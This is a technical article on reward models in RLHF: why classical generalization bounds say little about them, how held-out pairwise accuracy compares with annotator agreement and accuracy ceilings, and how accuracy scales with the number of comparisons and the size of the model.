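# Generalization bounds for reward models and their measured accuracy on held-out preferences

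## Reward models, held-out accuracy and what a generalization bound promises

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number estimating how good people would find the response. Developers train it on human comparisons. An annotator marks the better of two responses to a prompt, and the network learns to give that response the higher score. The developers then train a chatbot to produce responses that score well. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), depends on how well the reward model scores responses that no annotator has compared. Statistical learning theory addresses this kind of problem with generalization bounds. A generalization bound is a limit on a model's error on new data that holds with high probability and is computed from the model's error on the training data and a measure of its complexity.

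Classical generalization bounds give no information about the accuracy of reward models. A fairly ordinary reward model might have 7 billion parameters and be trained on 100,000 comparisons, many of which a second annotator would have labelled the other way. On fresh comparisons of the same kind, such a model typically picks the preferred response 65 to 75% of the time. That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, even though a network of this size could have memorized its training labels and learned nothing else. Some classical bounds depend on the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of networks can label in every possible way. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, point out that the VC dimension is usually at least as large as the number of parameters, so the bound on the error falls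 below 100% only when there are about as many examples as parameters. The reward model here has 70,000 parameters for every comparison, far too many for such a bound to be informative.

### From a preference pair to a loss

Developers almost always build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a linear layer (the "scalar head") that maps the network's internal state after the final word to one number. The head is tiny, so nearly all the parameters come from the language model. Reward models range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on human preference sets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs.

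Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on RLHF, gives an example of a preference pair. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones; response B mentions the atmosphere "and stuff" and concludes that it's basically physics. The annotator prefers A. Suppose the untrained head happens to give A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. To turn the scores into a prediction, the developer assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which the chance of preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference of their rewards:

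P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The scores differ by 0.8, so the predicted chance that the annotator prefers A is 0.69. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference. The log-loss on a pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed label, which here is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the annotator had chosen B, the loss would have been −ln 0.31 = 1.17. A model that gives both responses in every pair equal scores has a loss of ln 2 = 0.69 on each pair.

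Training adjusts the weights to lower the average log-loss, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. Each pair's effect on the weights is scaled by one minus the probability that the model gave to the observed label, which is 0.31 in the example. This factor is close to zero for pairs that the model confidently ranks correctly and close to one for pairs that it confidently ranks the wrong way. An easy pair that an annotator mislabeled therefore has a large effect on the weights, and a large network that sees the error often enough can memorize it. This is presumably part of why developers, as Lambert notes, usually go through the preference data only once.

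The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. It ignores the size of the difference between the scores. A model that scores response A 4 points above response B is no more accurate on that pair than one that scores A 0.8 points above B, but its log-loss is much lower if A is the preferred response and much higher if B is.

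### Where the error comes from

The *population risk* of a reward model is its expected loss on a new pair from the same source as the training pairs. The loss may be the log-loss or the 0–1 loss, which is one for a wrong ranking and zero for a right one. Under the 0–1 loss, the population risk is one minus the pairwise accuracy. The *training risk* is the average loss on the training pairs. The *generalization gap* is the population risk minus the training risk, and the *excess risk* is the population risk minus the lowest risk that any predictor could attain.

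The population risk of a trained model then splits into a sum:

risk of the trained model = label noise + approximation error + estimation error.

Label noise sets the lowest attainable risk. If 69% of annotators would prefer A in the example above, a predictor that knew everything about annotators would still get 31% of the labels on such pairs wrong, and its expected log-loss could not go below 0.62. Individual people are also inconsistent. In a small test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs a second time after three days and chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons.

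Approximation error is the further loss that remains even with the best reward model the chosen architecture can express. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that the architecture generally cannot express the true human reward. The assumption is reasonable because human preferences, as Lambert observes in *Lecture 8*, depend on context and framing and can form cycles, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A network that gives each response one score cannot represent a cycle, because if it scores A above B and B above C, it must score A above C.

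The remaining error is estimation error, the difference in error rate between the trained model and the best one in its family. It arises because the training set is finite, so more comparisons should reduce it. Suppose that on some dataset no predictor could exceed 76% accuracy, the best model in the family would reach 74%, and the trained model reaches 70%. The trained model's 30% error consists of 24 points of label noise, 2 of approximation error and 4 of estimation error, and its excess risk is 6 points. If it ranks 78% of its training pairs correctly, the generalization gap is 8 points, and the model has fitted some of the noise.

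A reward model can have a small gap between training and test accuracy and still be inaccurate. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes reward models trained on scientists' ratings of hypotheses. When the data included pairs whose order followed from other pairs (A over C, given A over B and B over C), accuracy neared 90% on the training data but stayed below 60% on the test data. The researchers left such pairs out to prevent this overfitting, but their best model still levelled off at about 61%, so a guarantee about the gap alone would have missed most of the problem.

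### Measuring accuracy on pairs held back

The plain way to find out how a reward model does on new comparisons is to hold some back. Hoeffding's inequality, a basic result about averages of independent bounded quantities, turns the held-out score into a guarantee. For a fixed model and m held-out pairs, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|held-out accuracy − true accuracy| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)).

With m = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.019. If a model ranks 70% of 5,000 held-out pairs correctly, its true accuracy is between 68.1% and 71.9%, at 95% confidence. The formula does not depend on the number of parameters. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this kind of result a test-set bound and gives an exact version that is tighter. He stresses that the only assumption one cannot verify is that the examples are independent draws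 from one source.

Small test sets leave a wide margin of error. In *DualEval* (2026), a publicly available reward model agreed with the human choice on 57.3% of 195 coding pairs. Hoeffding's margin at that size is 9.7 points, so the result does not rule out random guessing. The margin also assumes independent pairs, but preference datasets often contain several pairs from one prompt. If 5,000 pairs come from only 1,000 independent prompts, five to each, it is safer to count prompts, which increases the margin from 1.9 to 4.3 points.

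The model must also be fixed before anyone looks at the held-out pairs. Suppose a developer saves 100 versions of a reward model during training and keeps the one that does best on the 5,000 pairs. The guarantee then has to hold for all 100 versions at once, which replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(200/δ) and widens the margin to 2.9 points. The increase is modest because the margin depends on the number of versions only through its logarithm.

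A training-set bound applies the same reasoning to the pairs that the model learned from. Training amounts to choosing one candidate out of every possible setting of the weights, and the bound has to cover that choice. In the form that Langford calls the Occam's Razor bound, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every candidate h simultaneously,

true error of h ≤ training error of h + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)),

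where P is a set of weights on the candidates, adding up to at most one, that someone has fixed before seeing the data. Now give equal weight to every setting of 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each. There are 2 to the power of 112 billion such settings, and with 100,000 training pairs the square root comes to about 623. An error rate cannot exceed 1. All the later ingenuity in this field goes into replacing that figure by something smaller, on the grounds that training reaches only a special corner of the possible settings.

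Langford gives two reasons to study training-set bounds even when 5,000 held-out labels are enough to measure accuracy. Held-out examples can't be used for training, which matters little to a developer with 100,000 comparisons but is serious for one with 7,000. Training-set bounds can also guide the design of learning algorithms. For reward models, the more important reason is explanation. A held-out test can certify that accuracy is 70%, but it doesn't explain why accuracy is 70% rather than 55%, or predict how much another 100,000 comparisons would improve it. The result also doesn't extend to other data. Ackermann and colleagues describe how the reward model becomes inaccurate as RLHF moves the chatbot's responses away from those that annotators compared, so that the score keeps rising while the quality that people perceive stalls or falls. Training-set bounds have a poor reputation as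 a means of certification, even among people who teach them. Forsyth, in *A Little Learning Theory*, calls them "far too loose to have any practical significance".

### Why it is hard to beat chance

A bound is *vacuous* if it guarantees no more than random guessing would achieve, but authors apply this standard differently. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, follow the common practice of asking for an error bound below 100%, while Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, compare theirs with a uniform guess over all the words in the model's vocabulary. The second convention is the right one for preferences, and it is much harder to meet. A coin flip ranks half of all pairs correctly, so a model with 65 to 75% accuracy is only 15 to 25 points better than chance, and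 the slack in a useful bound must be smaller than that margin. The margin is sometimes narrower still. Four 7-billion-parameter models that Wang and colleagues trained on votes from internet forums predicted human choices on Chatbot Arena with 55 to 63% accuracy.

Dziugaite and Roy trained networks to sort handwritten digits into two classes and obtained error bounds of 16 to 22%, while the error on held-out data was about 3%. The bounds were 13 to 19 points above the measured error, but the result was still a breakthrough because 22% is far below the 50% expected from guessing. With the same slack, a reward model with an error of 30% would have a bound of 43 to 49%. At an error of 35%, the upper end of the range would exceed 50% and be vacuous. This comparison is generous to the reward model, because the sharper inequalities behind such bounds are tightest when the error is near zero and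 lose that advantage as it approaches one half. More recent work gives some hope. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) obtained bounds within 6 to 11% of the measured accuracy for language models with billions of parameters, on tasks with checkable answers and after drastically compressing the trained changes to the weights. With slack of that size, a reward model with 70% accuracy would have a guaranteed accuracy in the low sixties.

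With log-loss, the gap between guessing and the best attainable result is narrower still. If annotators split 70 to 30 on every pair, the lowest attainable log-loss is 0.611, only 0.082 below the 0.693 of a model that always guesses. Log-loss has no upper limit unless the rewards are bounded, and Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the range of the loss. If score differences are restricted to between −4 and 4, the range is 4, and the margin for a test-set bound from 5,000 held-out pairs is 0.077, nearly the whole gap. An inequality that used the measured variance of the losses would do better, but training-set bounds are usually looser than test-set bounds, so one on log-loss may still struggle to show that a model beats guessing.

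### What to ask of a bound

Beating chance cannot be the only requirement, since a bound may do so and still explain little. Valle-Pérez and Louis list seven things that a good theory of generalization should deliver, among them the correct trend as the training set grows and as the architecture changes. They cite work by Nagarajan and Kolter in which some bounds based on the sizes of the weights increase with more training data while the measured error falls. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) asks in addition that a bound shrink at the same rate as the real gap, and concludes that no bound known at the time met all of its criteria together. For reward models, whose labels are so noisy, the demands come down to these:

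1. Is the value of the bound better than chance?
2. Does it move in the right direction, and at the right speed, as the amount of data and the size of the model change?
3. Does it give the level at which accuracy stops rising?

The last of these arises only in noisy problems, and the standard forms of bound are not designed for it. In a bound of the form "training error plus complexity", the level of error depends on the training error, which someone has to measure. Bounds on estimation error omit the level. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound of this second kind for reward models. When training and test pairs come from the same chatbot, the trained model's log-loss exceeds that of the best model in its family by at most 4ℜ + C√(2 ln(2/δ)/N), where N is the number of training pairs, C is the largest possible loss and ℜ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the family can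 fit random labels. With 100,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, the second term is below 0.01 × C, so the bound depends almost entirely on ℜ. For networks with bounded weights, both terms go to zero as N grows, and the trained model approaches the best one in its family, whether that model ranks 95% or 60% of new pairs correctly.

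## Measured accuracy on human labels and how often people agree

A bound on estimation error doesn't determine the level at which accuracy stops rising, so that level has to be measured. On most sets of human comparisons, reward models rank between 60 and 75% of held-out pairs correctly, which is also roughly how often two people agree about the same pair. Annotator agreement can differ by more than 10 points from the accuracy ceiling (the best accuracy any predictor could reach when labels are partly random), so this match doesn't show that the models have learned everything they can from the labels.

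### Early measurements at OpenAI

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, hired people to compare short summaries of Reddit posts and trained reward models on about 65,000 comparisons. Most pairs went to a single annotator, but 10 to 20% of each annotator's work came from a shared pool, and the researchers labelled some pairs themselves. Across the training data, annotators agreed with researchers 73% of the time, with a standard error of 3 points, and with each other 72% of the time. The rate ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Using the majority vote of three annotators instead of one annotator's label raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Researchers who had discussed the comparisons with each other agreed about 95% of the time,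 so some of the disagreement presumably comes from haste or unclear criteria, and careful procedure can remove it.

The same group tested its reward models on summaries of news articles, which were not in the training data. The larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, matched the annotators' preferences on 66.5% of pairs, while the annotators agreed with each other on 66.9%.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, took similar measurements for InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that they trained to follow instructions. The annotators who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. To find out whether a reward model merely learns the tastes of the people who trained it, the researchers divided the annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, leaving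 out each group in turn. Accuracy was 72.4 ± 0.4% on annotators from the training groups and 69.6 ± 0.9% on the group left out. (An appendix attaches the two figures to the opposite cases, but the main text is explicit and describes the second as a small decrease.)

In both projects, then, a reward model came within half a point of annotator agreement.

### From agreement to a ceiling

Suppose that a share p of all annotators would prefer response A in some pair, and that each label comes from an annotator picked independently at random. The best a predictor can do is choose the response that most annotators prefer, which matches the label with probability max(p, 1 − p). Two annotators give the same label with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaging over all pairs gives

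accuracy ceiling = mean of max(p, 1 − p),

annotator agreement a = mean of p² + (1 − p)².

The two are easier to compare in terms of the majority's lead, u = |2p − 1|, which is 0 when annotators split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. The ceiling is then (1 + mean of u)/2, and agreement is (1 + mean of u²)/2. Since u lies between 0 and 1, u² is never larger than u, so the ceiling is at least a. In the other direction, the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so the mean of u is at most √(2a − 1). Together,

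a ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

When two annotators agree 73% of the time (a = 0.73), the highest accuracy any predictor can reach on their labels is between 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. The limit is 73% if annotators are unanimous on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the other 54%. It is 84% if they split 84 to 16 on every pair, since a predictor can then always pick the majority choice.

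A reward model can predict held-out labels better than a single annotator, even when no test data has leaked into training. An annotator gives one noisy label per pair, while a model trained on many such labels can learn which response most annotators prefer. That majority preference predicts the next person's label better than another individual's label does.

The two extreme cases also differ in the lowest attainable log-loss, which is 0.37 when annotators are either unanimous or evenly split, and 0.44 when they split 84 to 16 on every comparison. Of two datasets with equal agreement, the one that permits higher accuracy may therefore also have the higher minimum log-loss.

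The three-person vote in the summary data narrows the range. If all the disagreement had come from evenly split pairs, voting would have gained nothing, because the majority of three coin flips is just another coin flip, and agreement with the researchers would have stayed at 72%. If every pair had had the same split, it would have risen to 78%. The measured 77% is close to the second case. More exactly, if a researcher counts as one more annotator from the same population, a majority of three agrees with a single person at the rate

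1/2 + (3 × mean of u² − mean of u⁴)/4.

The rates of 72% and 77% then give 0.44 for the mean of u² and 0.24 for the mean of u⁴. By Hölder's inequality, the mean of u is at least √(0.44³/0.24), or 0.60, which puts the ceiling between 80% and 83%. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in these rates. If the vote had raised agreement only to 76%, the lower end would be 78%. Still, a reward model that does no better than a single annotator on these data could probably gain several percentage points.

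The same caution applies to the news summaries. Agreement of 66.9% allows a ceiling anywhere from 67 to 79%. It would be surprising if a model trained only on comparisons of Reddit summaries had reached the ceiling for news.

### Clear pairs and close pairs

The accuracy ceiling depends on how many pairs are close in quality. Meta recorded this directly when it collected a large set of comparisons for its Llama 2 chatbots in 2023, by asking annotators to rate how much better the preferred response was on a four-step scale. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch of annotations for testing. The models' pairwise accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

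| Reward model and test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model, safety pairs | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Helpfulness model, safety pairs | 89.9 | 73.2 | 63.8 | 54.5 | 62.8 |
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |
| Safety model, helpfulness pairs | 64.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 56.2 |

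The safety model ranked 94% of the clearest safety pairs correctly and did little better than chance on pairs where the annotators themselves were unsure. Its overall accuracy of 64.5% mostly reflects how common close pairs are in the test. For the columns to average out to that figure, more than half of the safety pairs must belong to the two weakest categories. A developer could raise the headline number considerably by dropping those pairs, without improving the model at all. (The share of near-ties also affects how fast error can fall with more data, which learning theorists express through a margin condition.)

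In the table, however, the helpfulness model got 19% of helpfulness pairs wrong even where the annotator saw a significant difference. Label noise could hardly cause so many errors on such clear pairs, so the model itself probably accounts for much of the error.

Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to improve summaries with small edits, then checked how often the reward model and a separate group of people preferred the edited version. Overall, the 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred it 82.8% of the time and people 84.1%, but these similar averages hid the model's bias towards longer summaries. When the edit made the summary shorter, people still preferred it 76.4% of the time and the model only 62.6%.

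### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used 16,038 comparisons from 6,120 of its users to measure how often various models predicted the vote, excluding ties. The best reward model, with 70 billion parameters, was right 66.6% of the time. An ensemble of general-purpose language models acting as judges reached 68.6%. Many different systems scored in the mid to high sixties, but that doesn't show that higher accuracy is impossible.

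More recent figures suggest it was not. *DualEval* includes results for a 32-billion-parameter reward model that the site's operator trained on more than five million preference pairs. Among votes with a clear winner, the model picked the winner in 73.9% of 195 coding pairs, 87.5% of 120 mathematics pairs, 71.5% of 200 pairs on specialist knowledge and 74.2% of 376 everyday requests, or 75% of all 891 pairs. The publicly available reward model whose coding result appeared in the previous section was right on 62% of the same pairs, so these votes were not simply easy to predict.

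The two years are only loosely comparable because the questions and chatbots had changed, and the samples are small. Hoeffding's margin is 7 points for the everyday requests and 12 for mathematics. The high score in mathematics is still plausible, because voters can often see that one answer is wrong, and such pairs are rarely close. It is unknown how close 75% is to the highest achievable accuracy. Each Arena comparison has only one vote, from the user who asked the question, so nobody can calculate annotator agreement from these votes.

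### Five votes per pair

A dataset with several votes on every pair allows a much better estimate. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, recruited two groups of five professional designers to compare pictures from four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. Each criterion had 80 prompts with six pairs per prompt, for a total of 4,320 pairs with five votes each. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of the pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%. The researchers trained a small network on these votes, using features from a large vision-language model that they left unchanged. The network picked the majority's choice on 61.1% of held-out pairs.

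They compare this with a ceiling of 74.1%, which they describe as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four, and conclude that the network falls 13 points short of a human. But the formula doesn't match that description. It calculates the share of the five votes that went to the winner, so each designer is compared with a majority that can include their own vote. Five people flipping coins would score 69% on this measure.

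The vote splits allow a correction that compares each designer with the majority of the other four. On a unanimous pair, all five designers agree with that majority. On a 4–1 pair, four of the five do. On a 3–2 pair, each of the three designers on the winning side sees the other four split 2–2, and the two on the losing side disagree with the majority. If a tie counts as half an agreement, a designer agrees with the majority of the other four on an average of 60% of pairs, which is about the network's accuracy.

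This doesn't mean the network had reached the ceiling. The splits also imply that two designers agree on just 58% of pairs, which puts the ceiling for predicting one designer's choice between 58 and 69%. The ceiling for predicting the majority of five is higher, because the majority is less noisy. The network's errors also suggest that it was below the ceiling, since it chose the winner on only 65% of the pairs on which all five designers agreed.

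Zhu and colleagues calculate a second ceiling of 76.7% by assuming a predictor that is perfect on the clearer pairs and guesses on the 3–2 splits. They advise readers to suspect a leak when accuracy on these data exceeds 78%. But a 3–2 split is weak evidence about the wider population of designers, and a predictor can do better than guess on it, as their own network did by getting 60% of the 3–2 pairs right.

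### A benchmark without voters

An accuracy of 70% can also have causes unrelated to annotators. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four responses to a request in different styles, then rewrite the request four times so that each version best fit a different response. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone who wants a precise legal definition, while a chatty explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models scored the intended response higher in 69.97% of pairs and ranked it first among all four about 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

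The labels here follow from how the researchers built the requests. Language models checked the quality of every item, and people inspected a random fifth of them. Some items may still be ambiguous, but disagreement between annotators sets no limit near 70%, and most of the remaining 30 points must be the reward models' own error. The best performer was the same public model that predicted 62% of the Arena votes above. Its two scores are not far apart, yet on the Arena an unknown part of the shortfall is noise that no model could remove. (None of the 24 models had trained on this benchmark, so the result is also an instance of the drop in accuracy that reward models suffer on unfamiliar data.)

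### Where the ceiling calculation can go wrong

The formulas assume that annotators label independently and come from one population. Lasting differences between people break this assumption. Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of all annotators always prefer the shorter response and half the longer one. Agreement is 50%, and a model without the annotator's identity as input cannot exceed 50% accuracy, but a model with it could predict every label. The 2.8-point drop that Ouyang and colleagues measured on new annotators is a mild form of the same effect, because the reward model had learned the average preferences of four groups and the fifth group's were slightly different. In the design data, where five designers judged aesthetics, the pair that disagreed most included the same designer on all five criteria. A developer who estimates agreement from one set of annotators and measures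 accuracy on another is comparing numbers from two populations, each with its own ceiling on accuracy.

Agreement rates also depend on how ties are handled. Stiennon and colleagues excluded pairs on which either person had expressed indifference, and both sets of Arena results leave out ties too. If annotators find 20% of pairs indistinguishable and agree on 73% of the rest, then forcing them to choose every time would produce agreement on half of the indistinguishable pairs and 68% of pairs overall. Comparing a reward model's accuracy on all pairs with the 73% would make the model look 5 points worse than it is. Meta kept the pairs on which its annotators were unsure, which is one reason its overall accuracies look low next to OpenAI's.

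Taking test labels from a majority vote can raise the highest accuracy a predictor can reach. If annotators split 84 to 16 on every pair, two of them agree 73% of the time, and a perfect predictor matches 84% of single labels but 93% of three-person majorities. If annotators are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, with the same 73% agreement rate, a perfect predictor matches 73% of single labels and 73% of majorities. Accuracy against majority labels is therefore not comparable with the rate at which two individuals agree.

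Dependence between pairs from the same prompt does not change the accuracy ceiling, but it widens the margin of error and can disrupt training. The InstructGPT annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 preference pairs whose labels cannot contradict each other. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

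### Estimated noise rates in public datasets

If label noise means the share of labels that go against the majority of annotators, it equals one minus the accuracy ceiling, so an agreement rate of 73% implies noise of 16 to 27%. Some researchers instead try to estimate noise without asking anyone to label a pair twice. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied Cleanlab, a program that flags labels at odds with a classifier's predictions, to five public datasets. It flagged 39.0% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and 47.8% in SHP, Stanford's collection of preferences from internet forums. It flagged far fewer in UltraFeedback (6.1%), HelpSteer (3.6%) and PKU-SafeRLHF (1.4%).

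The figures of 39.0% for HH-RLHF and 47.8% for SHP are too high to be noise rates in the sense used here, because they would limit any predictor's accuracy to 61% and 52%. Meta's helpfulness model had already reached 72% on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, 71% on the harmlessness part and 80% on SHP. The classifier must therefore have flagged many correct labels. One likely reason is that Pan and colleagues treat each response separately instead of comparing the two in a pair. A response that lost to an excellent alternative may be better than one that beat a poor alternative, but a classifier given one response at a time cannot take the alternative into account.

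None of these rates, including the low ones, can substitute for measured annotator agreement. The UltraFeedback labels came from GPT-4, so a low rate there may show only that GPT-4 is consistent, and it isn't evidence of how often people would agree with GPT-4. The HelpSteer labels were originally ratings of single responses on a scale from 0 to 4, not comparisons between responses.

### Why a bound on excess risk cannot give the level

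In terms of pairwise accuracy, and ignoring approximation error, a bound on excess risk has the form

accuracy of the trained model ≥ accuracy ceiling − ε,

where ε depends on the number of comparisons and the complexity of the family of models. In its standard form the guarantee holds however people happen to label the pairs, and for that reason it contains no information about how they do. Suppose ε is 4 points for some network and 100,000 training pairs. If annotators always agree, the guaranteed accuracy is 96%. If they split 84 to 16 on every pair, it is 80%. If they are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, it is 69%, even though agreement is 73% in both of the last two cases. The network, the number of pairs and ε are the same throughout.

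Some generalization bounds add a complexity term to the training error. When the network is large, the training error is a poor guide to the accuracy ceiling, because a network that has memorized its training labels has a training error near zero whether the ceiling is 73% or 96%. The complexity term must then cover the whole gap between the training error and the held-out error.

Predicting where accuracy will level off requires additional information about the annotators. Two labels per pair are enough to estimate agreement, but at 73% agreement they leave an 11-point range for the ceiling, wider than the estimation error that the bound is meant to control. A third label doesn't help, because the chance that three people all agree depends only on the mean of u², which agreement between two people already gives. With four labels, one can compare a vote of three people with the fourth person's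 choice, which narrowed the range to a few points for the Reddit summaries. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per pair so they could cover more pairs, but agreement can't be measured directly from a dataset that has only single labels.

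## Training runs that vary the amount of data and the size of the model

Researchers train the same kind of reward model several times with different numbers of comparisons or parameters, then score each version on the same held-out pairs to find out how fast accuracy approaches its ceiling. On human labels, doubling the data typically adds about one percentage point of accuracy. Larger models are usually more accurate too, but on some tests neither more data nor a larger model helps.

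### Points per doubling

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of their comparisons of Reddit summaries. On held-out comparisons from the same collection, doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Over the full ranges, accuracy rose roughly 3 points with an eightfold increase in data and 11 points with an eightyfold increase in model size.

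Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, covered a wider range of sizes. They trained seven models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. Because each model saw every comparison only once, its accuracy partway through training also indicates what a smaller dataset would have achieved. For the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF they fitted the formula

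accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. They don't give the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, as is usual, doubling the data adds 0.015 × 0.693, or 1.0 points, and doubling the parameters adds 0.5. (In base ten the gains would be less than half as large.) With 80,000 comparisons, the formula gives 65.7% for the smallest model and 71.5% for the largest, which has 4,000 times as many parameters. Raising accuracy from 72% to 80% with data alone would take about 200 times as many comparisons, or 17 million.

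The formula puts no ceiling on accuracy, so it must fail eventually, but the data cover too narrow a range to show where. Suppose accuracy actually approaches a ceiling of 80%, and each doubling of the data shrinks the remaining distance by a tenth. Between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, that curve stays within 0.2 points of the logarithmic formula, a difference too small to detect on a test set of about 5,000 pairs. Even at 1.3 million comparisons, the two would be only 1.4 points apart. A trend that looks logarithmic therefore doesn't show that the ceiling is far away.

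On about 320 test pairs, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the hired annotators only 63% of the time. If the researchers count as further annotators from the same population, this agreement rate limits accuracy to at most 76%, and the formula would predict more than that at around a million comparisons. The true limit is probably higher, since Bai and colleagues suspect that this sample was unusually hard, and their models were several points less accurate on it than usual.

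The same team trained models on the Reddit summaries and found no simple trend. Accuracy changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion. The team suggests this may be because a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries. The 1.8 points per doubling that Stiennon and colleagues measured on these data could therefore be the average of a jump and flatter stretches on either side, which would make it a poor predictor of the gain from the next doubling.

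The larger Anthropic models were also less sensitive to the mixture of training data. When the researchers gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest.

### Larger collections and unfamiliar tests

For its Llama 2 chatbots, Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons of its own and added 1.5 million from public datasets. It trained reward models of several sizes as the collection grew. Larger models were more accurate for a similar amount of data, and accuracy was still rising when collection ended. The trend is hard to attribute to quantity alone, because the new comparisons came in weekly batches from steadily better chatbots. Later pairs may also have been harder to rank, since Bai and colleagues found that accuracy drops when both responses have high scores.

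Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, varied the size of each of four public datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and Chatbot Arena votes. They trained models with 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, more data raised accuracy, but the 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling of the data than the smaller ones. The gain also depended heavily on the dataset. It was largest for PKU-SafeRLHF, an average of 2.4 to 4.7% per doubling depending on the model. To get within 5% of its final accuracy, a model needed at least half of PKU-SafeRLHF but only 10 to 25% of HH-RLHF.

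Results were less regular on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs that test chat, reasoning and safety. For most datasets and categories, additional data did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. In one comparison, training on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF produced higher accuracy than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. The choice of data mattered more than the amount because the test pairs came from a different source than the training pairs.

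Shen and colleagues also flipped 30% of the training labels at random to test how much damage wrong labels do. The models kept between 79 and 95% of their peak accuracy, and the researchers call the datasets extremely robust to noise. But this measure understates the damage, since guessing already scores 50%. A model with a peak accuracy of 70% that kept 79% of it would score 55%, losing three quarters of its lead over chance. The loss is closer to what simple statistics would suggest on UltraFeedback and the Arena votes, where models kept 92 to 95%. Flipping 30% of labels shrinks the majority's lead on each pair to 40% of its former size, so when most pairs are close, a learner needs about six times as many of them to reach the same precision. At Bai and colleagues' rate, cutting a dataset to a sixth would lower accuracy by nearly 3 points, and these models would have lost 3 to 6 points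 if their peak accuracy was about 70%.

### Fifteen million pairs from StackExchange

In the largest of these experiments, Wang and colleagues used existing votes from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. They chose StackExchange over Reddit and Quora after a trial with 800,000 pairs from each. They trained language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs, in a single pass with 10,000 pairs per update.

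Throughout training, the researchers measured log-loss on test sets from other sources, divided into three groups. The *adversarial* sets contain responses with a planted flaw, such as a factual error or a well-written answer to a different question. On all three adversarial sets, loss fell as a power law at every model size, so each doubling of the data cut the loss by the same proportion.

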